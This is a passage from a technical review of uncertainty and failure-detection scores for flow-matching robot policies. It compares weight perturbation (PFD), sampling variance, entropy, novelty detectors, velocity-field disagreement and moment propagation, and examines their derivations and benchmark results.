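The low-rank form saves memory. A square matrix 2,048 wide has about 4.2 million entries, but A and B together have only about 262,000 when r = 64. It does not aim the noise at directions that the data left free, however. Each entry of ABᵀ is a sum of 64 products of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance 64, and different entries are uncorrelated. After scaling, every entry of ΔW has variance

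64σ² / d_in

The covariance is therefore isotropic within each matrix. To first order, the expected score is a constant times the squared sensitivity, as in the drawer example. Including the unperturbed policy among the five variants changes only the constant.

The noise may also be too large for a first-order formula to be accurate. At π0.5's setting of σ = 0.6, each noise entry has a standard deviation of 4.8/√d_in, while a common initialisation rule draws the weights themselves with a standard deviation of 1/√d_in. The comparison is rough, since trained weights can be much larger and much of the signal bypasses the perturbed matrices. Still, it is a reason to check how well the perturbed policies fit the demonstrations, which Lee and Har do not report doing.

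When the perturbations stay fixed during a run, each variant behaves like one alternative policy, and new draws cannot cause the score to change from one decision to the next. But four draws are a small sample of the possible perturbations. If a set happens to produce unusually large disagreement, it may do so throughout the run, and averaging five decisions will not remove the effect.

#### Weights or activations?

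Keller and colleagues describe PFD as perturbing hidden activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, but in the current version of Lee and Har's paper it perturbs weights. Keller and colleagues may have been describing an earlier version or the effect of the perturbation. Changing the weights does add something to the activations, because if h is the input to a perturbed matrix, the output changes from W₀h to W₀h + ΔWh. But the added term depends on h, and the same ΔW acts on every input throughout the run, so the perturbed network represents one alternative policy. Adding fresh noise directly to the activations would not represent a single policy like this.

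### How training-free is the method?

The strength σ is PFD's most important setting. If it is too small, the variants hardly differ, and if it is too large, the perturbed policies no longer resemble the original. Lee and Har chose σ by trying several values on runs they had labelled as successes or failures and keeping the one with the highest AUROC. The table lists their values.

| Policy and conditions | Chosen σ | AUROC on the tuning runs | Values with similar results |
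|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary LIBERO-10 | 0.6 | 0.892 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, ordinary LIBERO-10 | 0.05 | 0.958 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| π0.5, real robot arm with a green cup | 0.1 | 0.750 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

The best σ differs by a factor of 12 between the two policies in simulation, where the perturbed layers also differ. It differs by a factor of 6 between π0.5 in simulation and π0.5 fine-tuned for the real arm. An engineer therefore can't simply copy σ from one setting to another. On the real arm, the AUROC was already below chance, at 0.40, when σ was 0.3, half the best value for π0.5 in simulation.

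The tuning data support only a rough range for σ. The runs on the real arm included 20 successes and 10 failures, which give 200 success-failure pairs. The AUROC of 0.75 at σ = 0.1 therefore reflects just two more correctly ranked pairs than the 0.74 at σ = 0.15. All the searches also used K = 2, so each score compared the original policy with a single perturbed one.

Lee and Har call PFD "training-free", and they do not update the policy's weights or fit an auxiliary model, but choosing σ in this way still requires some labelled failures. They criticise other detectors, including *SAFE*, for relying on labelled successes and failures, because failures can be expensive and unsafe to collect. PFD uses the labelled runs to choose only one number, which takes much less data than training a detector, and none of those runs came from the shifted conditions on which Lee and Har later tested the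 method.

The choice of σ also affects what the score means. The σ that maximises AUROC best separates failures from successes, whatever caused the failures, but it does not estimate how far the weights can vary and still fit the data. An engineer could instead choose the largest σ at which the perturbed policies still predict held-out demonstrations almost as well as the original. This would require no examples of failure and would be closer to the idea of plausible weights, though it might detect failures less well.

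### Limits of the Bayesian argument

Even an accurate posterior can give poor predictions under distribution shift. Izmailov and colleagues found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that networks with carefully approximated posteriors could perform worse on shifted inputs than a single conventionally trained network. Part of their explanation is that some weights don't affect the network's outputs on the training data, so the posterior leaves them as uncertain as the prior did.

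If a camera pixel is black in every training image, the weight w attached to it never affects the fit, so its posterior is the prior, say a standard Gaussian. Conventional training with a penalty on large weights produces a single network with w pushed to 0. If a reflection later turns the pixel white, the change has no effect on the single network but affects networks drawn from the posterior in different ways. For example, if the pixel now has value 1 and feeds a unit that outputs max(0, w), the unit's average output over the posterior is about 0.4, compared with 0 in the single network. This error can spread to the final prediction.

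PFD avoids part of this problem because the robot executes the original policy's actions, not an average. The variation among the drawn networks also correctly shows that the training data did not determine w. But if the reflection has nothing to do with the task, the original policy handles it correctly and the alarm is false. Knowing the posterior better would not prevent that false alarm.

Ensembles can fail in the opposite way, by agreeing where the data provide little information. Keller and colleagues note that separately trained copies often converge to similar functions, and that their spread can follow the noise in the data more closely than the density of the data. In the drawer example, if every copy fits the demonstrations as well as possible, every copy sets w₂ to the force in the single, noisy demonstration without a handle. The copies then agree completely, although the posterior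 variance of w₂ is 1. Without that demonstration, training would never change w₂, and the copies would disagree because each would keep its random starting value. Weight perturbation would still give some uncertainty after that demonstration, but in this example it would give the same amount for the well-known drawer.

Small perturbations also test only weights near one solution. Suppose a policy outputs a = tanh(5θ), where −1 means push a drawer and +1 means pull it, and the data support θ = −1 and θ = +1 equally well. The between-model variance is almost 1, the maximum for actions between −1 and +1. But at θ = 1 the sensitivity is only 0.0009, because the tanh curve is nearly flat there. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in θ changes the action by about 0.0001, so the perturbed policies all pull and the policy appears confident. The Laplace approximation around θ = 1 would also miss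 the solution at θ = −1.

Keller and colleagues observe that a score which underestimates the spread can still guide decisions if it ranks situations correctly, though it isn't guaranteed to. Here the ranking is wrong, since the score is close to its minimum when the uncertainty is close to its maximum. An ensemble could find both solutions if its copies started from different random values of θ. An engineer could then perturb each copy to explore the weights around it, but this would require training the ensemble as well as running the perturbed variants.

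## Separating weight uncertainty from generation noise

An engineer can estimate model uncertainty from how much actions differ across several plausible versions of a policy, which can come from an ensemble or from weight perturbation. In a generative policy, the actions also depend on the noise z, so Lee and Har give every version the same z and vary only the weights. Their score leaves out the variation that noise causes by itself, but it can still be larger than the epistemic term in the law of total variance.

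### Three parts of the variance

Take one observation and a single action number f(θ, z), where θ follows the posterior and z is independent of θ. We can always write the action as

f(θ, z) = m + g(θ) + h(z) + r(θ, z)

Here m is the average action over all weights and noise. The term g(θ) is the mean action of the policy with weights θ, minus m. The term h(z) is the average action that the plausible policies produce from noise z, minus m. The remainder r(θ, z) is non-zero when the same noise has different effects in different policies.

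By construction, r averages to 0 over z for any θ, and over θ for any z. The products of g, h and r therefore also average to 0, and the variances add:

Var(f) = V_θ + V_z + V_θz

V_θ is the variance of g (the weight part), V_z is the variance of h (the noise part), and V_θz is the variance of r (the interaction).

If we hold z fixed and vary θ, h(z) is a constant, so only g and r contribute to the variance. If we hold θ fixed and vary z, only h and r contribute. Averaging over whatever we held fixed gives

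E_z[Var_θ(f)] = V_θ + V_θz

E_θ[Var_z(f)] = V_z + V_θz

A shared-noise score such as PFD's estimates the first quantity, if we ignore that PFD's perturbations are not draws from the posterior. Redrawing z estimates the second, which is the within-model term in the law of total variance. Both scores include the interaction, whereas the epistemic (between-model) term is V_θ alone.

The table shows the split for two equally plausible models, A and B. The function sign(z) is −1 for negative noise and +1 for positive noise, so a policy that outputs sign(z) goes left or right with equal probability.

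| Model A | Model B | V_θ | V_z | V_θz | Shared-noise score | Sampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| sign(z) | sign(z) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| sign(z) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| sign(z) | −sign(z) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have no interaction, so the shared-noise score equals the epistemic term. The third row is the earlier case in which model A steers around an obstacle and model B drives into it. Including the interaction is an advantage here because it makes the shared-noise score positive even though V_θ is 0.

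The problem is in the last row, where models A and B both go left half the time and right half the time, so no number of actions could show which model produced them. V_θ and the mutual information between action and weights are both 0. But for any given z the two models go in opposite directions, so the shared-noise score is 1, the same as for two models that always disagree.

On average, the shared-noise score can overestimate V_θ but never underestimate it. To isolate V_θ, an engineer could run every model on the same n noise draws, average each model's actions, and take the variance between those averages. This estimates V_θ + V_θz/n, so the interaction term shrinks as n grows. With five variants and eight draws, this requires 40 action chunks instead of five. Averaging would also shrink the score in the third row towards 0, although one of the two models hits the obstacle. A better score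 would be positive in the third row and 0 in the last. Mutual information meets both conditions, as does the shared-noise score in an ideal flow-matching policy.

### Why ideal flow matching excludes the sign flip

Flow matching trains the velocity u(x, t) to equal the average of a − ε over all the straight lines from noise ε to a demonstrated action a that pass through x at time t. On such a line, a − ε equals (a − x)/(1 − t), so the ideal velocity is

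u(x, t) = (E[a | x, t] − x) / (1 − t)

The expectation depends only on the distribution of actions at the observation and on the known way of mixing them with noise. Two ideal models with the same action distribution therefore have the same velocity field and turn the same z into the same action, so their shared-noise score is 0. If their distributions differ, some values of z must lead to different actions, and the score is positive. The sign flip cannot occur between ideal models, because it requires two models with the same action distribution to turn the same z into different actions.

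A trained network only approximates the ideal field, but when the action is a single number, an exact flip is still impossible if the learned field is smooth and the sampler follows it accurately. Paths cannot cross, because two that met would have the same velocity from then on. A lower starting value therefore always leads to a lower action.

However, an action chunk has many numbers, and with two or more of them, paths can go around each other. Suppose the correct actions at some observation follow a standard Gaussian in the plane. The ideal field then returns every starting point z to where it began, so the action is z. A second model adds a swirl to this field that carries every point half a turn around the origin, so its action is −z. The cloud of points is round at every moment, so the swirl never changes its distribution. If both models are equally plausible, the variance between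 their actions at a shared z averages 1 for each number, and all of it is interaction.

Training discourages such a swirl because any departure from the ideal velocity increases the squared error, but it does so directly only at observations like those in the training data. At unfamiliar observations, where the score matters most, the network's error could include some swirl. A full half-turn seems unlikely between copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint, or between a policy and its slightly perturbed variants, but smaller turns could still inflate the score.

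### Velocity-field disagreement

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, start from the mutual information and arrive at a score that compares velocities, which they call velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

For two distributions p and q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D(p ‖ q) = E_p[log(p/q)]. The mutual information between the action and the weights is the average divergence from each plausible policy's action distribution to the posterior predictive distribution. With M separately trained policies as stand-ins for draws from the posterior, this becomes

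(1/M) Σ_i D(p_i ‖ (1/M) Σ_j p_j) ≤ (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j D(p_i ‖ p_j)

The inequality holds because the divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence to a mixture is at most the average of the divergences to its components. Pairwise divergences therefore give an approximate upper bound on the mutual information. The bound can be loose because the mutual information for two policies cannot exceed 1 bit, while the divergence between them can be infinite.

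Computing these divergences directly would require the probability density of each sampled action chunk, which is very expensive in high dimensions. The derivation avoids densities by following the divergence through the sampler. At t = 0 both policies start from the same Gaussian noise, so the divergence is 0. The final divergence is therefore the total of its growth between t = 0 and t = 1. Probability moves along each policy's velocity field without any being gained or lost, and integration by parts then gives the rate of growth as

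dD/dt = E[(u₁ − u₂) · (∇log p₁ − ∇log p₂)]

where x comes from the first policy's partly finished samples. For an ideal flow-matching field, the gradient of the log-density follows from the velocity:

∇log p(x) = (t·u(x, t) − x) / (1 − t)

When we subtract one policy's gradient from the other's, the x terms cancel and leave t/(1 − t) times the difference in velocity. The final result is

D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [t / (1 − t)] · E‖u₁(x, t) − u₂(x, t)‖² dt

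Römer and colleagues write the flow time as s, so their weight is s/(1 − s). This weight gives more influence to differences late in sampling, when x contains less noise.

The formula holds in a simple case where the two policies' actions are single numbers, each Gaussian with variance 1, and their means are 1 apart. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.5. The policies' ideal velocities differ by (1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²) at every x, and putting this difference into the integral also gives 0.5. A sum over ten sampling steps gives 0.498.

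#### Computing the score with two policies

With a two-member ensemble, the calculation has five steps:

1. Draw a small batch of noise vectors for each policy.
2. At the current time t, evaluate both velocity fields at the first policy's partly finished samples, and average the squared difference over the batch.
3. Do the same at the second policy's partly finished samples.
4. Average the two results, multiply by t/(1 − t) and by the step size, and add the product to the score.
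5. Move each policy's samples forward with its own velocity, and repeat from step 2 until t = 1.

Both networks always receive the same x, so noise alone cannot create a difference between them. Action-L2, a simpler ensemble score that Römer and colleagues use for comparison, lacks this property because it measures the average distance between action chunks that different members generate from independent noise. If two identical members output sign(z), half of the pairs are 2 apart and the score is 1.

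The weight t/(1 − t) grows without limit as t approaches 1, but with ten steps the last comparison is at t = 0.9, where the weight is 9. When policies are nearly deterministic, this cut-off makes the score reflect how far apart the actions are as well as whether they differ, which is arguably more useful to a robot than the mutual information. For the earlier pair of models that always output −1 and −0.99, the true divergence is infinite. With ideal fields and ten steps, however, VFD is about 104 times the squared distance between the actions, which gives a score of about 0.01. For outputs of −1 and +1, the score is about 417. The drawback is that the scale depends on the number of steps. With 100 steps, the factor of 104 becomes about 11,900, so scores are comparable only if the sampler settings are the same.

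#### Where the derivation stops

The theorem requires densities and velocity fields that are smooth before t = 1, tails that shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and velocities and log-density ratios that grow no faster than a polynomial. A more restrictive condition is that each velocity field must be the ideal one for its own action distribution, because the gradient formula depends on this. Römer and colleagues stated the theorem for learned fields in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, they more accurately state it for ideal fields and then apply the same expression to learned ones.

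The two models that differ by a swirl have identical action distributions, so the true divergence between them is 0. But their velocities differ almost everywhere, and with ten steps VFD is more than 20. VFD, like PFD, can therefore overestimate model uncertainty when models differ in how they map noise to actions.

A toy experiment in the first version of the paper suggests that the score can still work with imperfect fields. Römer and colleagues trained five small flow-matching models on 4,000 inputs from a ring, with a known two-peaked distribution of outputs at each input. VFD was high far from the ring, and its map closely resembled a map of the divergence between the learned and true distributions. But the inputs and outputs each had only two dimensions, so the result provides little evidence about learned fields for a whole action chunk.

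VFD adds relatively little computation when the ensemble is small. In real-robot tests, VFD with two ensemble members, four flow times and eight noise draws added 89 milliseconds per decision, so inference took 1.53 times as long as the base policy's. With four members, it added 251 milliseconds. With two members, one flow time and one noise draw, it added 32 milliseconds.

### How BayesDiff loses variance

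Instead of running the sampler once for every set of weights, a method can run it once and keep track of how uncertain the partly finished action x has become. This is moment propagation. BayesDiff, which Kou and colleagues introduced for diffusion models in 2024, combines it with a last-layer Laplace posterior. For a single action number and T steps of size Δt = 1/T, the variance P of x changes according to

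P_{i+1} = P_i + 2Δt·Cov(x_i, u_i) + Δt²·Var(u_i)

The formula is exact if all three terms are correct. BayesDiff estimates the covariance by scattering points around the current mean and evaluating the trained network at each one. This captures how velocity changes with x, but misses the covariance that arises because the same uncertain weights produced both x and the next velocity.

The earlier example of a constant velocity error shows the missing part on its own. Let u = θ everywhere, where θ has variance 1. The final variance is 1 if one draw of θ is kept for all T steps, and 1/T if θ is drawn independently at each step. BayesDiff returns 1/T because the velocity does not depend on x, which makes its covariance estimate 0. The table works through the formula for T = 4.

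| After step | True covariance of x and θ | Variance with the covariance | Variance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4/16 | 2/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 3/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

Both methods agree after the first step because x did not depend on θ when that step began. In later steps, θ tends to push x further in the direction it has already pushed it. A calculation that omits the covariance between x and θ treats these pushes as unrelated.

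The 1/T limit that Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues prove for velocity fields in general requires two conditions. The trained velocity field must be Lipschitz in x with constant L, meaning that the velocities at two points a distance d apart differ by at most L·d. The summed variance of the velocity under the posterior must also stay below some σ²_max that does not depend on T. BayesDiff's total variance, added up over all the numbers in the chunk, then satisfies

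total variance ≤ e^(2L) · σ²_max / T

Each step multiplies the existing variance by at most (1 + L/T)², so T steps multiply it by at most e^(2L). Each step also adds at most σ²_max/T², so the T steps together add at most σ²_max/T before this multiplication. With L = 0 and σ²_max = 1, the bound is 1/T, which equals the result for constant velocity.

Tracking covariances between the numbers in the chunk does not help, because the missing covariance is between those numbers and the weights. The proof also covers diffusion samplers that inject fresh noise at every step. For these samplers, the bound has one term for weight uncertainty, which shrinks as 1/T, and another for the injected noise, which does not shrink. So with enough steps, almost all the variance that BayesDiff reports would come from generation noise.

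### Coherent Moment Propagation

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' remedy, Coherent Moment Propagation (CoMP), tracks the missing covariance. It approximates one sampling step by a linear function of small changes in x and θ:

δx_{i+1} = A·δx_i + B·δθ

where A = I + Δt·∂u/∂x and B = Δt·∂u/∂θ. The weight change δθ has no step index because it stays the same throughout. If Σ is the posterior covariance of the weights and C is the covariance between x and θ, each step updates

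C ← AC + BΣ

P ← APAᵀ + ACBᵀ + BCᵀAᵀ + BΣBᵀ

using the old value of C in the second line. The two middle terms are the ones that BayesDiff omits. For constant velocity, A is 1 and B is 1/T, and these updates reproduce the table's third column. In general, CoMP's total variance is at most e^(2L)·σ²_max, with no division by T. An upper bound alone doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, so that question requires an experiment.

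CoMP has two versions, named after variants of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking moving objects. CoMP-EKF (extended Kalman filter) calculates ∂u/∂x exactly, which takes one backward pass through the network for each of the D values in the chunk. CoMP-UKF (unscented Kalman filter) instead sends 2D + 1 chosen points through each sampling step, and can account for some of the curvature that a linear approximation misses.

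Like PFD, both versions start from one noise vector z and calculate the variance due to the weights at that z. Averaged over z, this variance would estimate V_θ + V_θz. CoMP corrects how a shared-noise score is calculated, but it does not separate V_θ from V_θz.

#### The covariance check

To test the calculation, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues trained a 29-million-parameter flow-matching policy on each of three tasks from the robomimic simulation benchmark. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations and generated chunks of 16 actions in 50 steps. For each of 150 observations per task, they drew 6,000 sets of last-layer weights from a Laplace posterior, ran the sampler with each set from the same starting noise, and used the covariance of the resulting chunks as the reference.

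The median BayesDiff estimate was 6% to 23% of the reference variance, depending on the task, while both versions of CoMP came within 0.2% of it. CoMP also reproduced the relationships between numbers in the chunk fairly well. Its discrepancy was within 10% of the reference's own, while BayesDiff's was 13 to 16 times the reference's.

BayesDiff also ranked the observations poorly, which makes the underestimate more serious. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues used the reference to select the ten most uncertain and ten least uncertain observations in each task, then repeated the calculation with 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps. BayesDiff placed at most 40% of them in the correct group, and which ones it placed correctly depended on the number of steps. CoMP placed 77% to 93% correctly, and its ranking was stable across step counts.

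The reference is an approximation because it comes from a last-layer Laplace posterior. Its 6,000 draws vary only the last layer, so they exclude functions whose earlier layers differ, such as those that process the camera image differently. The agreement to within 0.2% shows that CoMP propagates this posterior through the sampler accurately, but not that the posterior represents what the demonstrations left undetermined. The observations also came from the demonstration data, so the check did not test either method under distribution shift.

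#### What the calculation costs

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues timed the scores on one A100 GPU. Their π0.5 produces 70 numbers per chunk, and their SmolVLA produces 350. The VFD timings here use 16 draws from a Laplace posterior instead of a two-member trained ensemble, which helps explain why they are so much higher than Römer and colleagues' timings.

| Method | π0.5, seconds per decision | π0.5, peak memory (GB) | SmolVLA, seconds per decision | SmolVLA, peak memory (GB) |
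|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.91 | 7.8 | 0.98 | 1.4 |
| VFD | 1.80 | 10.5 | 1.11 | 1.9 |
| CoMP-EKF | 2.13 | 8.3 | 10.98 | 1.9 |
| CoMP-UKF | 1.85 | 10.8 | 3.38 | 4.6 |

The amount of computation CoMP needs depends heavily on chunk length. CoMP-UKF needs 141 points per sampling step for π0.5 but 701 for SmolVLA. At π0's top control rate, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second, so a score that takes 1.85 seconds would arrive after the motion ended. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for offline work, or where missing a failure would be worse than waiting.

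Fitting the posterior takes less compute than training another policy. For SmolVLA, fitting took 1.8 GPU-hours, while training a second copy took 6.5. For π0.5, fitting took 21 minutes.

Drawing a few sets of weights and keeping each one fixed through the sampler also avoids variance collapse, without tracking covariances, but it introduces sampling error. For a single action value with a Gaussian distribution, a variance estimated from n draws has a relative standard error of √(2/(n − 1)), which is 71% for five draws and 12% for 141. CoMP has no such error for a given z. With either approach, one would still have to repeat the calculation for several values of z to measure how much the score depends on the noise.

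## Which scores predict failure under distribution shift

Lee and Har ran the most direct comparison between redrawing the noise and perturbing the weights. They tested π0.5 in 6,000 runs on 12 LIBERO-PRO suites, which apply a position, environment or object shift to each of LIBERO's four suites. Sampling variance and PFD were both calculated as the variance across five action chunks. The only difference was that sampling variance redrew the noise z, while PFD perturbed the weights.

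Mean AUROC was 0.866 for PFD and 0.814 for sampling variance, and PFD scored higher in all 12 suites. The table also shows ACE (the entropy of the sampled positions) and RND (a novelty detector).

| Suite and shift | RND | Sampling variance | ACE | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, position | 0.815 | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.961 |
| Object, position | 0.604 | 0.484 | 0.428 | 0.640 |
| Goal, position | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
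| LIBERO-10, position | 0.614 | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.852 |
| Spatial, environment | 0.927 | 0.794 | 0.888 | 0.823 |
| Object, environment | 0.559 | 0.775 | 0.779 | 0.803 |
| Goal, environment | 0.832 | 0.736 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| LIBERO-10, environment | 0.747 | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.872 |
| Spatial, object | 0.968 | 0.877 | 0.844 | 0.947 |
| Object, object | 0.630 | 0.948 | 0.848 | 0.958 |
| Goal, object | 0.732 | 0.856 | 0.951 | 0.892 |
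| LIBERO-10, object | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.914 | 0.878 |
| Mean | 0.736 | 0.814 | 0.843 | 0.866 |

PFD's lead over sampling variance was usually small, with a median of 0.034, but it reached 0.156 when objects moved in the object suite and 0.138 when the surroundings changed in the goal suite. Drawing more samples did not close the gap. Sampling variance averaged 0.806 with two chunks and 0.814 with five, while PFD averaged 0.852 with only two variants.

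When objects moved in the object suite, sampling variance predicted failure no better than chance. The policy may have confidently reached for the objects' old positions, which would explain this result. PFD, which perturbs the weights, also scored poorly at 0.640, so it exposed only some of these failures.

Lee and Har report no confidence intervals. With 250 failures and 250 successes, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of a little under 0.02, so a gap of 0.03 in any one suite could be due to chance. Both methods were scored on the same runs, however, which makes the difference between them more precise than this standard error suggests. Chance is a less likely explanation for PFD's higher AUROC in all 12 suites. If each suite were an independent coin toss, the probability of that result would be 1 in 4,096. The suites share a policy and many of their tasks, so the evidence is weaker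 than that figure suggests, but it still favours PFD over sampling variance for this policy.

Tuning may explain part of PFD's advantage over sampling variance, because Lee and Har tuned PFD's perturbation strength on labelled runs and sampling variance had no equivalent setting. They could have used the same runs to adjust the sampling score, for instance by choosing which of the seven action dimensions to include.

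### Entropy against variance

ACE also redraws only z, and Lee and Har computed it from the same five chunks they used for sampling variance. Yet it beat PFD in six of the 12 suites, including three of the four with environment shifts, where its mean AUROC was 0.874, against 0.843 for PFD. PFD had the higher mean under object shifts (0.919 to 0.889) and position shifts (0.836 to 0.765).

Most of PFD's overall lead over ACE comes from the object suite with moved objects. Without that suite, PFD averages 0.886 and ACE 0.880. Perturbing the weights therefore clearly beats resampling scored with the variance formula, but there is little evidence that it beats resampling in general.

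The choice of formula can matter more than the source of the variation. In the goal suite with changed surroundings, replacing variance with ACE raised the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.906 without changing the weights. Entropy may help because it is less sensitive than variance to a clean choice between two distant routes. But ACE also uses only the gripper's position, while the variance score includes its rotation and whether it is open, so it is unclear from the table which difference raised the AUROC.

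A score can use variation from either noise or perturbed weights, and can summarize it as either variance or entropy. Lee and Har tested three of these four combinations. Nobody seems to have computed the fourth, the entropy of the positions that perturbed weights produce. If it beat ACE as consistently as PFD beat sampling variance, the case for varying the weights would be much stronger.

### When the alarm goes off

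PFD also had the highest mean balanced accuracy, at 0.760, compared with 0.712 for sampling variance and 0.706 for ACE. However, sampling variance had higher balanced accuracy than PFD in four suites, one of them by a negligible margin, even though PFD had the higher AUROC in every suite.

On average, sampling variance raised the alarm 49% of the way through the failed runs it caught, earlier than PFD's 56%. Lee and Har left out suites in which a method caught fewer than 40% of failures or cleared fewer than 40% of successes. This removed two suites from the sampling average and none from PFD's. On the ten suites that both averages include, PFD's figure is 57%, so the excluded suites do not explain sampling's earlier warnings.

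The two methods may still have caught different failures within those suites, and a detector that raises more false alarms will tend to look faster. But if a robot is about to knock over a glass, an earlier, slightly less reliable warning could be more useful.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector measures how different an input is from familiar data, without estimating model uncertainty or action variability. Lee and Har tested two detectors that use features from the policy's final layer, just before it outputs an action chunk. They fitted both detectors to 50 successful ordinary runs per suite.

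PCA-KMeans compresses the features to a few dimensions, groups the familiar ones into clusters and scores a new input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. Random network distillation (RND) trains a small network to copy the output of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The small network's error is low for features like those it trained on and tends to be high for others, so RND uses this error as the score.

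Neither RND nor PCA-KMeans was dependable in simulation. RND's AUROC ranged from 0.968 for changed objects in the spatial suite to 0.542 for changed objects in LIBERO-10. PCA-KMeans averaged 0.625 and fell as low as 0.362, which means its scores there tended to be higher when the robot succeeded. In the object suite with changed objects, PCA-KMeans raised its alarm on average less than 4% of the way into the failed runs it caught, probably at the first decision. It was responding to how the scene looked before the robot had done anything wrong. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.525.

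On a real robot, RND predicted failure better than the other scores tested. Lee and Har fine-tuned π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of a robot arm placing a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup. The robot succeeded in 30 of 50 runs.

| Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Mean alarm time (% of run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 0.948 | 0.908 | 60 |
| PFD | 0.862 | 0.825 | 51 |
| PCA-KMeans | 0.822 | 0.733 | 51 |
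| Sampling variance | 0.803 | 0.800 | 48 |
| ACE | 0.716 | 0.725 | 33 |

Lee and Har suggest that novelty may correlate more closely with failure when a robot has only one task in a fairly constrained setting. The black cup was new in all 50 runs, so RND could not have separated failures from successes by detecting its colour alone. Perhaps the failing runs reached states that no successful run had visited, such as a gripper closed beside the cup.

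The test is too small to rank PFD above sampling variance. An AUROC from 20 failures and 30 successes has a standard error of about 0.06, as large as the gap between the two scores. Detecting one more failure would produce the 0.025 difference in balanced accuracy.

### Disagreement between trained copies

Römer and colleagues tested VFD, which compares the velocity fields of separately trained policies, in three settings:

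- Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block to a target, had 200 runs and no distribution shift.
- LIBERO-Plus changed the camera, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise or starting position of the robot in ten long tasks, for 1,800 runs.
- A real arm stacked bowls, placed a bowl on a plate and put a brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. It had 152 runs.

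Every threshold was calibrated on successful runs without the shift. VFD with two policies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.64 on Push-T, 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on the real arm. Its mean of 0.72 was 0.08 above that of the best competing method, logpZO, a novelty detector that learns the distribution of familiar observations. ACE averaged 0.61.

VFD's advantage over the novelty detectors came largely from raising fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for a version of RND. These policies often succeeded despite a new background, and plausible policies can agree about the action even when the image is new. But VFD needs a second trained policy. It also differs from ACE in its formula as well as its source of variation, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the source.

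A follow-up test on the real arm is closer to Lee and Har's comparison. Römer and colleagues replaced the second trained policy with a copy of the first and added Gaussian noise to the copy's weights. They scaled the noise to the spread of values in each weight matrix and kept it fixed for every run. To save time, they compared the two velocity fields at only one point in sampling, with one noise draw. Balanced accuracy was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a trained second policy with the same shortcuts and 0.78 for four trained policies without them.

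On these runs, ACE's balanced accuracy was 0.14 below the perturbed copy's, and STAC's was 0.25 below. STAC compares chunks sampled at one decision with those sampled at the previous one, so, like ACE, it depends on redrawing z with the weights fixed. These results support using weight perturbation to predict failure on a second policy, SmolVLA, though the disagreement formula was different.

Römer and colleagues chose the noise strengths for the vision-language network and the action expert from eight values each, and don't mention using separate runs to choose them. The figure of 0.68 may therefore be slightly too high. Nearby strengths gave 0.66 to 0.68, so the result does not depend on one exact setting. Perturbing only the action expert gave at most 0.62, which suggests that the useful disagreement came mostly from how the policy interprets its input.

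The reported spread of about 0.01 reflects different choices of calibration runs. The test runs included only 67 failures and 85 successes, which adds a standard error of about 0.04. So it isn't clear that a trained copy is better than a perturbed one here, but the gap to ACE and STAC is probably real.

### Better estimates of posterior variance

Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also tested failure detection. Every method they compared varies the weights, so their results show whether a more accurate estimate of the variance under a given posterior improves detection, but not whether varying the weights works better than varying the noise.

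In robomimic, some runs were unchanged, and the rest shifted the gripper's starting position by up to 20 cm. In two of the three tasks, the target object was also moved. In LIBERO-90, π0.5 ran on nine tasks that were not part of its fine-tuning and on which it succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The table gives balanced accuracy for the plain last-layer posterior and for the version with the policy's embeddings added to its input. GU, the only new method in the table, measures the spread of the final actions across 16 draws of the weights.

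| Method | robomimic, plain | robomimic, added embeddings | LIBERO-90, plain | LIBERO-90, added embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesDiff | 0.652 | 0.740 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
| GU | 0.738 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.741 |
| VFD with posterior draws | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.757 | 0.613 |
| CoMP-EKF | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| CoMP-UKF | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

CoMP-UKF was the best method on LIBERO-90 with either posterior, and close to the best on robomimic. However, VFD with two separately trained policies reached 0.831 on robomimic, and no method based on the last layer of a single policy came near that. This suggests that some useful disagreement lies in the earlier layers.

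Accuracy in estimating the posterior variance was a poor guide to performance. BayesDiff severely underestimated that variance in the earlier robomimic check, yet with the added embeddings it reached 0.740 on robomimic, only 0.033 behind CoMP-UKF. CoMP-EKF was almost exact in the same check, but on LIBERO-90 it did worse than GU. (The check used familiar observations, and Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues blame the EKF version's linear approximation for its weaker alarms.)

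The variance that CoMP approximates can be measured directly by drawing many sets of weights from the posterior. With 141 sets for each LIBERO-90 decision, this gave a balanced accuracy of 0.763, compared with 0.794 for CoMP-UKF. Because CoMP-UKF only approximates the variance, either sampling error lowered the direct method's accuracy, or CoMP-UKF's score contains something else that helps predict failure.

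### Velocity divergence under a graded shift

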